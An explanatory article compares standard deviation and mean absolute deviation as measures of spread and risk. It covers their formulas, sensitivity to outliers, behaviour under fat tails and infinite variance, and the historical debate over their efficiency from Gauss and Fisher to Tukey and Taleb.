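# Standard deviation and mean absolute deviation as measures of risk, and why people confuse them

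## What do the two measures of spread say?

Standard deviation (SD) and mean absolute deviation (MAD) both measure spread, or how far values tend to lie from their average. Scientists report spread alongside averages, and investors use it to gauge risk. The "volatility" of a share, for example, is the SD of its returns.

There are at least two ways to measure how much a temperature, a share price or a blood pressure varies "on average". The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it is almost always larger, sometimes by a lot.

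Both recipes start from the mean. For $n$ values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean is their sum divided by $n$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The deviation of a value is its difference from the mean, $x_i - \bar{x}$. Averaging the deviations directly is useless, because the positive and negative ones always cancel to exactly zero. Something has to remove the signs. The MAD simply drops them:

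$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - \bar{x}|$$

Squaring also removes the signs. The average of the squared deviations is the variance, and the SD is its square root, which brings the figure back from squared degrees or squared dollars to ordinary ones:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\text{variance}}$$

There is no purely logical reason to choose one measure over the other. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who built much of the early theory of measurement error on squared errors, admitted in 1821 that squaring was arbitrary. He added that Laplace's average of distances was just as arbitrary and less suited to analysis, as David recounts in *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (1998).

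### Five temperature changes

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the best-known critic of the SD, asked readers of his Edge essay *Standard Deviation* (2014) to measure the "average daily variations" in a town's temperature over the past five days. The changes were −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1. They add up to zero, so their mean is zero and each change equals its deviation from the mean.

| Change | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
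|---|---|---|
| −23 | 23 | 529 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 |
| −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **54** | **988** |

The MAD is 54/5 = 10.8 degrees. The variance is 988/5 = 197.6, and its square root gives an SD of 14.1 degrees.

Taleb's question, read literally, is about the size of the daily changes, while the SD and MAD both measure how far the changes are from their mean. The two coincide in this example because the mean change is zero, unlike in most real data. If a town warmed by exactly two degrees every day, the average daily change would be two degrees, but both the SD and the MAD of the changes would be zero.

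### Dividing by n or by n − 1

Taleb's essay gives an SD of 15.7, not 14.1, next to a MAD of 10.8. The 15.7 comes from dividing the 988 by four instead of five (988/4 = 247, and the square root of 247 is 15.7), while the 10.8 is 54 divided by five. About 1.7 of the 4.9 degrees between the two figures therefore come from the different divisors rather than from squaring. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats both figures a few pages after formulas that divide by $n$ for both measures.

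Taleb's mixture of divisors is a common convention. *Measures of Scale*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also divides by $n - 1$ for the SD and by $n$ for the average absolute deviation. The reason is that people usually want to estimate the spread of the larger population the five days came from, rather than the spread of the five days themselves. They don't know that population's true mean, so they use the sample's mean instead. The sample's mean is always a little too close to the middle of the sample, so distances measured from it come out too small.

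A small example shows the size of the correction. Let a quantity be 0 or 2 with equal chance, so that its true mean and variance are both 1. There are four equally likely samples of two: (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The squared distances from each sample's own mean add up to 0, 2, 2 and 0, which is 1 on average. Dividing each total by $n = 2$ gives an average variance of 0.5, half the true value, while dividing by $n - 1 = 1$ gives the true value of 1. According to David, Gauss found the general rule in 1823: if one estimates $k$ unknown quantities from the data, one must divide the sum of squares by $n - k$, where $k = 1$ if only the mean is estimated.

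No divisor is as well established for the MAD. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) also used $n - 1$ in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, but noted that it does not remove the bias as it does for the variance. It only reduced the bias in their simulations. An older correction removes the bias when the data are normal (the bell-shaped case described below). In 1856, C. A. F. Peters showed that the MAD of a normal sample is, on average, $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ times the population value, the same factor that separates the two versions of the SD.

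A fair comparison for the five temperatures treats both measures the same way. Taleb asked about the past five days, and the data cover all five, so dividing by five is the natural choice. This gives an SD of 14.1 and a mean absolute deviation of 10.8, a ratio of 1.30. Someone who wants to estimate the spread of the town's temperature changes in general can correct both figures, to 15.7 and 12.1, and the ratio is still 1.30. Taleb compares the corrected SD with the uncorrected mean absolute deviation, which gives 1.46. With a thousand observations, the choice of divisor changes the SD by only 0.05%, which is too little to matter.

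### How much lies within one SD, or one MAD

An SD of 14 degrees means little until one knows what share of days falls within 14 degrees of the mean, and that depends on the shape of the distribution. The usual reference shape is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its height at $x$ is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

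In a normal distribution, values quickly become rarer as you move away from the mean. Heights and many measurement errors are approximately normal. About 68% of values lie within one SD of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. Weisstein's *68-95-99.7 Rule* gives the share within $k$ SDs as $\text{erf}(k/\sqrt{2})$, where erf is the error function, which any statistics package can compute.

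The same formula works for the MAD. In a normal distribution, the MAD is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the SD. Putting $k = 0.798$ into the formula shows that 57.5% of values lie within one MAD of the mean. About 89% lie within two MADs.

If a town's daily temperature changes are normally distributed with mean zero and an SD of 10 degrees, the average size of a change is about 8 degrees. The change is smaller than 10 degrees on about 68 days in a hundred, and smaller than 8 on 57 or 58. Half the changes are smaller than about 6.7 degrees. The average is higher than this midpoint because a few big swings pull it up. Anyone who takes "the average deviation is 8" to mean that half the days fall on each side of 8 is therefore slightly wrong, even if they haven't confused the two measures.

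These percentages apply only to the normal distribution. They can be quite different for other distributions, and five observations are far too few to tell which distribution applies.

### Distance from which centre?

The MAD defined above uses distances from the mean, but many statisticians prefer distances from the median, the value with half the data on either side. Udny Yule, in the 1927 edition of *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, called the median "the natural origin to use" because the average distance is smallest when measured from it.

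Yule starts with any centre and moves it up by a small step. Every value above the centre is now one step closer, and every value below it is one step further away. The total distance shrinks as long as more values lie above the centre than below it, and stops shrinking when the two sides hold equal numbers, which is at the median. The total squared distance is smallest at the mean, because squaring gives far-off values more weight than near ones. The median therefore suits the mean absolute deviation, and the mean suits the standard deviation.

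Measuring from the median instead of the mean often makes little difference. The median of the five temperature changes is −1. The distances from it are 22, 8, 2, 21 and 0, which add up to 53, so the average distance is 10.6, compared with 10.8 from the mean. For 38 wage figures, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an average distance of 15.53 pence from the mean and 15 pence from the median. When a distribution is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so the two average distances are equal. Pinsky notes in *Computation and interpretation of mean absolute deviations by cumulative distribution functions* (2025) that the average distance from the median is never more than the average distance from the mean, which is never more than the SD.

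Writers differ on whether to measure absolute deviations from the mean or the median. Gerstenberger and Vogel use the median, and so does *A Robust Moment System Based on Absolute Deviations and Quantile Slicing* (2026). Taleb grants that the median is the natural centre but prefers the mean for questions about decisions. The mean has one advantage there, because people also use it as the expected gain or loss.

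The abbreviation "MAD" causes more trouble than the choice of centre does, because it also stands for the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances from the median rather than their average. For the five temperature changes, the distances in order are 0, 2, 8, 21 and 22, so the median absolute deviation is 8. It would still be 8 if the −23 were −2,300. NIST reserves "MAD" for this measure and calls the mean version AAD. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also uses "MAD" for the median version, but multiplies it by 1.4826 so that it matches the SD when the data are normal, which turns the 8 into 11.9. A reader could therefore see a "MAD" of 8, 10.6, 10.8 or 11.9 for the same five days, each correct under a different convention.

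### From spread to risk

Using a measure of spread to measure risk assumes that people fear an uncertain outcome's distance from the average, which is often not the case. Suppose one fund gains 1% in nine years out of ten and loses 9% in the tenth, while another loses 1% in nine years out of ten and gains 9% in the tenth. Both have an average return of zero, an SD of 3% and a MAD of 1.8%, but they differ in how often they lose money and in how much they lose in their worst year. Most investors would care a good deal which of the two they held, and neither measure of spread can help them choose.

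The mean absolute deviation (MAD), which drops the signs of the deviations instead of squaring them, also counts both upside and downside. Distances above the mean always add up to the same total as those below it (27 each for the five temperatures), so upside and downside contribute equally to the MAD whatever the shape of the distribution. The MAD is therefore exactly twice the average shortfall below the mean, counting values above the mean as zero.

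Neither measure alone gives the probability of a loss, which also depends on the mean and the shape of the distribution. If both funds earned ten percentage points more every year, neither could lose money, but their SDs and MADs would not change. A normally distributed return with a mean of 5% and an SD of 10% is negative about 31% of the time. For the two funds without the extra ten points, the same normal calculation gives a 50% chance of loss each, but the true figures are 10% and 90%.

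### Two claims about the standard deviation

In his essay, Taleb claims that anyone who uses an SD to make a decision will "act as if it were the expected mean deviation". In the temperature example, they would behave as though the typical day differed from the mean by 14.1 degrees, when the average distance is 10.8. He argues that the MAD should replace the SD in common use, with the SD left to mathematicians, physicists and the statisticians who derive limit theorems.

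Slips of the kind Taleb describes are easy to find. An online statistics course, in its chapter *Measures of Variability*, calculates an SD of 2.55 for the number of pets in nine households, then states that the count deviates from the mean by about 2.55 pets on average. The average deviation in those data is 2.0. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the correct formula for the SD but explains that it "quantifies the average deviation of each data point from the mean". Such loose wording is weak evidence of how people use the SD, and most of the direct evidence comes from one small survey from 2007.

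If people misread the SD, a clearer label or a second figure printed beside it might solve the problem without replacing it. The MAD might still be the better guide to some decisions even if nobody misread the SD. Yule conceded that the general nature of the SD is "not very readily comprehended", but in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* he still told students to use it always, "unless there is some very definite reason for preferring another measure".

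## Why do outliers weigh more in the standard deviation?

Of the five temperature changes, the two big swings, −23 and 20, make up 80% of the total distance from the mean but 94% of the total squared distance, so the three small changes barely affect the SD. An outlier, a value far from the rest, counts for more in the SD than in the MAD, and the difference grows as the outlier gets further from the rest.

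Squaring a distance multiplies it by itself, so the square can be read as a weighting, as Taleb does. The MAD gives every distance the same weight, while the variance weights each distance by its own size. Weighting the five temperature distances this way gives an average of 988/54 = 18.3 degrees, compared with a plain average of 10.8. The SD is the square root of the product of these two averages, so it always lies between them. Here the product is 10.8 × 18.3 = 197.6, which is the variance, and its square root is 14.1.

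### One outlier among many ordinary values

The fund described earlier that usually loses 1% and occasionally gains 9% belongs to a simple family of examples, with $n$ values at −1 and a single value at $+n$. The mean is zero, so the distances from it add up to $n + n = 2n$, and their squares to $n + n^2 = n(n+1)$. Dividing both totals by the number of values, $n+1$, gives

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{2n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{n+1}} = \sqrt{n}$$

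| $n$ | MAD | SD | SD/MAD | Outlier's share of total distance | Outlier's share of total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 1.74 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 5.05 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 99.9999% |

When a data set has $n$ equal values and one outlier, the outlier supplies half of the total distance from the mean, because the distances above the mean must balance those below it. But it supplies $n/(n+1)$ of the total squared distance, a share that quickly approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

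As $n$ grows, the outlier moves further from the mean but also becomes rarer. These two effects nearly cancel in the MAD, so it never reaches 2. The SD keeps growing because squaring gives the distance more weight. With a million ordinary values, neither measure matches any actual deviation, because every value is either 1 or 1,000,000 away from the mean.

Taleb uses the million-value case in his book and reports the same ratio of 500. The paper on the 2007 survey has a similar example with a ratio of 1,000. Its ordinary values are 0 instead of −1, and it averages all the values' distances from zero, which gives 1, all of it from the outlier. But the mean of those values is 1, so each of the million ordinary values is also 1 away from the mean, and the average distance from the mean is 2. The SD is about 1,000 either way. The correct ratio of SD to MAD is 500, because both measures use distances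 from the mean.

### The SD is never below the MAD

Write $d_i$ for the distance of the $i$-th value from the mean. The MAD is the average of these distances, and the distances themselves vary around it. Their variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$0 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \text{MAD})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 - \text{MAD}^2 = \text{SD}^2 - \text{MAD}^2$$

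The SD is therefore at least as large as the MAD. The two are equal only when every value is equally far from the mean, as with a bet that wins or loses one dollar on a fair coin toss. The gap between them grows as the distances from the mean become more unequal.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For any function that curves upwards, such as squaring, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Taleb illustrates it with pairs of distances that all average 1. The square root of the average square is 1 for the pair 1 and 1, 1.12 for 0.5 and 1.5, and 1.25 for 0.25 and 1.75.

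### The ratio for normal and fat-tailed data

The normal distribution's MAD of about 0.80 SDs comes from the formula for the bell curve. Set the mean to zero. The curve is symmetric, so the average distance is twice the integral over the positive half:

$$\text{MAD} = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,dx = \frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[-\sigma^2 e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big]_0^\infty = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

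The SD/MAD ratio is therefore $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.253, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

Student's t distributions are also bell-shaped but have fatter tails, which get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With three degrees of freedom, the SD is $\sqrt{3}$ and the MAD is $2\sqrt{3}/\pi$, so the ratio is $\pi/2$, or 1.57. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) describes this version as common in finance. Most of the other ratios below follow from the SDs and MADs that Gerstenberger and Vogel list for each distribution.

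| Distribution | SD/MAD |
|---|---|
| Two equally likely values | 1.00 |
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 1.15 |
| Normal | 1.25 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.29 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.36 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with exponential tails) | 1.41 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.57 |

The ratio can thus serve as a rough test for fat tails. Taleb plots it in a rolling one-month window for 47 years of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He treats 1.253 as the cut-off for fat tails and says that the SD in finance is often as high as 1.6 times the MAD.

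Changing volatility is one reason for such high figures. Suppose daily returns are normal within each month, but with an SD of 1% in half the months and 2% in the other half. Within any month, the ratio of SD to MAD is 1.25. For all the days together, the SD is 1.58% and the MAD is 1.20%, so the ratio is 1.32.

The usual alternative, kurtosis, averages fourth powers instead of squares, so it depends even more on single values. In the outlier family with $n = 10$, the outlier accounts for 99.9% of the sum of fourth powers. According to Taleb's Edge essay *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, one day in 1987 determined 80% of the kurtosis of the US stock market.

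The SD/MAD ratio is steadier, but a month is still very little data. With 21 normally distributed returns a month, the ratio would fall between about 1.1 and 1.4 in 95% of months and exceed 1.253 in roughly four months out of ten. A single month above 1.253 is therefore no evidence of fat tails, though a ratio that stays well above it for years is.

In very small samples the test can fail completely. If a faulty thermometer recorded the −23 in the temperature example as −2,300, the SD would jump from 14.1 to 922 and the MAD from 10.8 to 738, but the ratio would fall from 1.30 to 1.25, the value expected from normal data. This happens because the outlier moves the mean so far that the other four values are also far from it. The ratio for $N$ values cannot exceed $\sqrt{N/2}$, which is 1.58 for five values and 3.24 for 21.

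A high ratio can have causes other than fat tails. If a quantity is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance, the ratio is 3.16, even though the quantity never goes beyond 1. The test works best for data that are roughly bell-shaped.

### What one added point does

Statisticians use an influence function to describe how much a single point affects a measure. If a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of values at some point $x$ is mixed into a distribution, the influence function is the resulting change in the measure, divided by $\varepsilon$.

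For the variance, the mixing replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary squared distances, which average $\sigma^2$, with the squared distance $(x-\mu)^2$. The variance therefore changes by about $\varepsilon[(x-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2]$. A small change in a variance changes its square root by that amount divided by $2\sigma$. For the MAD of a symmetric distribution, the new distance simply replaces an average one:

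$$\text{IF}_{\text{SD}}(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2}{2\sigma}, \qquad \text{IF}_{\text{MAD}}(x) = |x-\mu| - \text{MAD}$$

An added point's effect on the standard deviation grows with the square of its distance from the mean, while its effect on the mean absolute deviation (MAD) grows linearly. When more values lie on one side of the mean than on the other, the effect on the MAD has an extra term, because the added point also shifts the mean. Segers (2014) derives this term in *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean*. It can make the effect grow up to twice as steeply on one side of the mean, but the growth is still linear.

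The table shows what happens when one point joins 1,000 normally distributed values.

| Distance of the added point from the mean | Change in SD | Change in MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 SDs | +4.8% | +1.2% |
| 20 SDs | +18% | +2.4% |
| 100 SDs | +231% | +13% |

Moving the added point from 10 to 20 SDs away from the mean roughly quadruples its effect on the SD and doubles its effect on the MAD. The square law no longer fits at 100 SDs, because it assumes that the added point makes only a small difference. Once a single point dominates the sample, the SD, like the MAD, grows in proportion to that point's distance, but far more steeply.

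In a normal distribution, an outlier raises the SD by a larger percentage than the MAD only if it lies more than about two SDs from the mean, as about 5% of values do. A point 1.5 SDs from the mean raises the MAD by a larger percentage.

Both influence functions are unbounded, so a single point far enough away can raise either measure without limit. Gerstenberger and Vogel therefore say that neither measure is robust in the modern sense, although the MAD is more robust than the SD. This extra robustness can help very little. In the faulty thermometer example, one reading multiplied the SD by 66 and the MAD by 68, while the median absolute deviation stayed at 8.

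### When the variance is infinite

The SD is never below the MAD, so any distribution with a finite SD also has a finite MAD. But some distributions with a finite MAD have an infinite variance, and therefore no finite SD.

The standard examples are power laws, in which the share of values further than $x$ from the mean falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the share falls. If $\alpha = 1.5$, we can sort the distances into bands that double in width: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Each band holds about 35% as many values as the one before, but those values are about twice as far from the mean, so the band adds about 70% as much to the average distance. Because the contributions keep shrinking at this rate, the average distance is finite, and it equals 3 if all distances are at least 1.

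The squared distances in each band are four times as large as in the band before. Each band therefore adds about 1.4 times as much (0.35 × 4) to the average squared distance as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. In general, the MAD is finite when $\alpha$ is above 1, and the SD when it is above 2.

Any actual sample still has a finite SD, because it contains a finite number of finite values. But the SD doesn't converge as the sample grows. With $\alpha = 1.5$, ten times as much data typically raises it by nearly half. The rise is also uneven, and Taleb shows a simulated series whose SD seems to converge until one observation makes it jump.

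In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot found similar behaviour in cotton prices. He calculated the average squared daily price change over longer and longer periods, and it kept moving erratically. Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, reports that the samples ran to 1,300 days and puts the exponent for cotton at about 1.7. Mandelbrot proposed that price changes follow "stable" distributions, a family in which sums of independent changes have the same shape as the changes themselves. Every member except the normal distribution has infinite variance.

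A finite MAD can still be hard to estimate. Segers shows that the sample MAD still approaches the true value when the variance is infinite, but more slowly. Halving the typical error normally takes four times as much data, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ it takes eight times as much. Taleb correctly cites the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of people own four-fifths of the wealth, as a case where the variance is infinite but the MAD is finite. That rule corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.14, however, and halving the error then takes about 280 times as much data. A finite MAD is of limited practical use if nobody can collect enough data to estimate it.

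### Why economists resisted infinite variance

Taleb blames the rejection of Mandelbrot's models on confusion between the two measures. He writes that many economists thought infinite variance meant infinite mean deviation and "freaked out because of the conflation".

However, the distinction was in print from the start. In a paper directly after Mandelbrot's in the same issue of the *Journal of Business*, the young economist Eugene Fama explained that the mean deviation stays finite as long as $\alpha$ is above 1, and recommended it over the variance for such data. Fama was not a typical economist, since Mandelbrot was one of his thesis advisers, but any economist who read both papers would have found the answer to the supposed confusion.

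The objections on record are different. *Fama and the emergence of econophysics* (Salazar, 2016) quotes the economist Paul Cootner, who warned in 1964 that if Mandelbrot was right, "almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete". Cootner's first example was least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. This worry doesn't depend on any confusion, because least squares relies on a finite variance and a finite MAD is not enough. *Benoit Mandelbrot and finance* (Fox, 2010) also describes economists' frustration at how hard the models were to work with. Salazar adds that physicists had no good way of handling infinite variance at the time either, and needed about 30 years to develop one.

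Later data also counted against the original 1963 model. Mandelbrot (2001), in *Scaling in financial prices*, acknowledges that Fama had observed tails with exponents above 2, and that Officer had found in 1972 that some prices clearly contradicted the model. Mandelbrot's own later model allows a finite variance. For Australian shares, Annaert, De Ceuster and Hodgson (2005) got conflicting estimates of the exponent from two methods. The simulations they used to decide between the two favoured a finite variance.

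None of this restored the normal distribution. Salazar notes that as late as 1970, Fama still held that Mandelbrot's distributions fitted the data better. Some economists may well have made the mistake Taleb describes, but he names none, and the documented objections are enough to explain the resistance.

The SD can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. Taleb uses the MAD even for power laws with an exponent above 2, because the sample variance can be too unstable to be informative.

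## Which measure is estimated more accurately from a sample?

Two researchers who each measure a hundred people from the same population will get slightly different SDs and MADs. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples.

To compare how precisely the two measures are estimated, statisticians divide each standard error by the true value of its measure, which gives a relative error. Comparing the standard errors directly would be misleading. For normal data the MAD is 20% smaller than the SD, so its estimates would vary less even if they were no more precise. The relative efficiency of the MAD is the square of the SD's relative error divided by the square of the MAD's. If it is 0.5, estimating the MAD as precisely as the SD takes twice as many observations.

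### 114 observations instead of 100

Suppose we know the true mean. The sample MAD is then a plain average of $n$ distances. The variance of a single distance is $\sigma^2 - \text{MAD}^2$, as in the proof that the SD is never below the MAD, and averaging $n$ independent distances divides this by $n$. The squared relative error of the MAD is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2 - \text{MAD}^2}{n\,\text{MAD}^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{MAD}^2} - 1\right)$$

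The sample variance is an average too, but of squared distances. If $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of the distances, a single squared distance has a variance of $\mu_4 - \sigma^4$. An error of 2% in the variance makes an error of only about 1% in its square root, so the squared relative error of the SD is a quarter of the variance's:

$$\frac{1}{4n}\left(\frac{\mu_4}{\sigma^4} - 1\right)$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the relative efficiency of the MAD in large samples:

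$$\frac{\mu_4/\sigma^4 - 1}{4\,(\sigma^2/\text{MAD}^2 - 1)}$$

In a normal distribution, $\mu_4 = 3\sigma^4$ and $\sigma^2/\text{MAD}^2 = \pi/2$, so the formula gives $2/(2\pi - 4) = 1/(\pi - 2)$, or 0.876. The reciprocal is $\pi - 2 \approx 1.14$, so it takes about 114 observations to estimate the MAD as precisely as the SD can be estimated from 100. Having to estimate the mean as well does not change this result when the distribution is symmetric and the sample is large.

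The SD is estimated slightly more accurately than the MAD when the data are normal. With 100 observations, its standard error is 7.1% of the true value, compared with 7.6% for the MAD.

In 1816 Gauss, in *On the determination of the precision of observations*, compared estimates based on the first six powers of the errors and found that squares gave the most accurate one. To match the accuracy of squares with 100 observations, he needed 109 observations with cubes, 114 with absolute errors, 133 with fourth powers and 251 with sixth powers.

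Gauss nevertheless thought the absolute errors could always be used, because they were easier to calculate with and only slightly less precise. He tried both methods on 48 observations of the Pole Star by the astronomer Friedrich Bessel. The absolute errors gave a "probable error" (the size that half of all errors exceed) of 1.065 seconds of arc, and the squares gave 1.024. The 4% gap is well within the standard error of either method, which is 10 or 11% for 48 observations. Bessel had reported 1.067, so Gauss guessed that he had used absolute errors.

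### The dispute that led to sufficiency

Textbooks repeated the conclusion that squares are better. Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, found the comparison of 114 with 100 in a textbook of 1884. The astronomer Arthur Eddington disagreed in *Stellar Movements* (1914). He was studying how the speeds of stars depend on their direction, and preferred plain speeds to squared ones because squaring exaggerates the effect of a few exceptional stars. He wrote that the average residual is likewise a better way to judge the error of a series of observations than the average squared residual. He acknowledged in a footnote that most textbooks advised the opposite, but said of his own view that "it can be shown to be true".

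In *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1920) set out to correct him. According to Aldrich, the correction took only the first third of the paper, plus another page or so to show that raising deviations to any other power gives no more accurate an estimate than squaring them. Fisher did not know that much of this had been found before. The German geodesist Friedrich Helmert had derived the sampling variance of the MAD in 1876, as David reports.

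Fisher then worked out how the two estimates vary together and found a new result, that the MAD of a normal sample provides no information about $\sigma$ beyond what its SD provides.

Two observations are enough to see why. Suppose they come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Their joint probability density is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$$

This formula depends on the data only through the sum of squares. The samples (0, 5) and (3, 4) both have a sum of squares of 25, so they are equally likely whatever $\sigma$ is. Their average distances from zero are 2.5 and 3.5, but this difference provides no information about $\sigma$.

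It doesn't work the other way round. The samples (0, 8) and (4, 4) have the same average distance, 4, but their sums of squares are 64 and 32. The first sample is 37% as likely as the second if $\sigma$ is 4, and 78% as likely if $\sigma$ is 8. Someone who recorded only the average distance would lose this evidence about $\sigma$.

Fisher (1922) named the property sufficiency. In the same paper he called an estimate efficient if, in large samples, it follows a normal distribution with the smallest possible standard deviation. Both ideas became central to statistics, and Aldrich notes that the SD was the only sufficient statistic the 1922 paper presented. The paper grew partly out of the reply to Eddington, but Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, argues that it was also considerably influenced by a 1916 challenge from the statistician Karl Pearson, which Fisher did not acknowledge.

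Fisher's proof settles the matter only for normal data. In a Laplace distribution with a known centre, the probability of a sample depends on the sum of the absolute distances from the centre instead of the sum of squares. So the average distance is the sufficient statistic, and once it is known, the SD adds no information about the spread of the distribution.

*Stellar Movements* itself gives an example of data that are not normal. For one large group of stars, a normal curve predicted that about three would have speeds between 60 and 80 kilometres per second along the line of sight, but astronomers observed 11. There were also more slow stars than predicted. Eddington remarked that mixing normal distributions with different spreads would produce such a distribution, and that the group was probably not homogeneous. He was wrong about errors that follow the normal curve, but he had good reason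 to distrust squared deviations for stars like these.

### A little contamination

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that a small departure from the normal distribution can reverse the ranking and make the MAD more efficient than the SD. In his model, most observations come from one normal distribution, and a small share come from another with the same mean but three times the SD. He found that the MAD becomes more efficient once that share reaches 0.8%. Gerstenberger and Vogel recalculated the break-even share and got 0.175%, or about one observation in 570. Their simulations support the lower figure.

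Such a tiny share matters because the precision of the SD depends on the average fourth power of the distances from the mean. An observation from the wider distribution is, on average, three times as far from the mean as an ordinary one, so it counts 81 times as much in that average. A contamination of 0.175% raises the average distance by 0.35% and the average square by 1.4%, but the average fourth power by 14%. The SD therefore loses its advantage in precision, while the MAD becomes only slightly less precise.

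Tukey also pointed out that it is almost impossible to tell a sample with so little contamination from a normal one. Among 500 purely normal observations, an average of 1.35 lie more than three SDs from the mean. Contamination of 0.175% adds fewer than 0.3 to that number, and about 42% of samples of this size would contain no contaminated observations. A researcher whose data look normal therefore can't be sure that the SD is the more precise measure.

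The difference becomes large with more contamination. The relative efficiency of the MAD is 1.35 at 0.8% contamination and about 2 at 5%, where estimating the SD takes about twice as many observations for the same accuracy.

### Other distributions and small samples

Gerstenberger and Vogel also compared the measures for distributions with fatter and thinner tails. To check whether the large-sample theory holds for small samples, they simulated 100,000 samples of each size. The table shows the relative efficiency of the MAD. Values above 1 mean that the MAD is more precise than the SD.

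| Distribution | 5 values | 10 values | 50 values | 500 values | Large-sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Normal with 0.8% contamination | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Laplace | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2.35 |

The choice matters little with five observations, except for uniform data. Most samples of five contain no extreme value, so the SD's sensitivity to extremes rarely reduces its accuracy. With 0.8% contamination, Tukey's break-even share, the two measures are equally accurate at this sample size.

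For Student's t distributions with up to 15 degrees of freedom, the MAD is estimated more accurately than the standard deviation in large samples. Its relative efficiency is 1.006 at 15 degrees of freedom and 0.995 at 16, so the two measures are practically equal in accuracy over a wide range around that point. The MAD's advantage grows quickly as the tails get fatter, with its relative efficiency rising from 1.12 at 10 degrees of freedom to 1.61 at 6 and 2.35 at 5.

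A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom or fewer has an infinite average fourth power. If it has more than two, the sample SD still converges to the true value, but so slowly that the MAD's relative efficiency rises without limit as the sample grows. This includes the distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Taleb describes as common in finance.

For uniform data, by contrast, the SD is estimated more accurately. Uniform data have no tails, so there are no extreme values for squaring to magnify, and it takes 167 observations to estimate the MAD as accurately as the SD with 100. Few real quantities are exactly uniform, but scores on a short scale with a fixed minimum and maximum can come close.

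### Gorard's case for the MAD

Gerstenberger and Vogel place their work in an old debate that the education researcher Stephen Gorard revived in 2005. Gorard argued that the MAD is the more efficient estimate in practice, where data contain small errors or are not perfectly normal. He also considered it easier to learn and less affected by extreme values. He doubted that the original reasons for preferring the SD were still valid, if they ever had been.

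The claim about efficiency is right when the imperfections are rare large errors, but small errors spread over all the observations don't help the MAD. If someone measures a normally distributed quantity with an instrument whose errors are also normal, the readings are normal too, and the MAD's relative efficiency stays at 0.876. Data can also depart from normality by having thinner tails, and then the SD's lead is larger.

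What the researcher wants to estimate also matters. A relative efficiency of 2 means that the sample MAD estimates the population MAD more accurately than the sample SD estimates the population SD. This does not make the MAD a better way to estimate the SD, because the efficiency calculation rescales one measure to the other using their true ratio. Gerstenberger and Vogel note that nobody can do this in practice without already knowing the SD.

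In Tukey's model with 5% contamination, the true SD/MAD ratio is 1.35, so a researcher who assumes normality and multiplies the MAD by 1.25 gets an SD that is 7% too low. More data will not correct this error. Beyond about 200 observations, the sample SD is typically closer to the true SD than this converted estimate is, even though the sample MAD estimates the true MAD with a smaller relative error. With samples that large, anyone who needs the SD for a later calculation is better off calculating it directly. The MAD's higher efficiency is useful to people who want the average distance itself.

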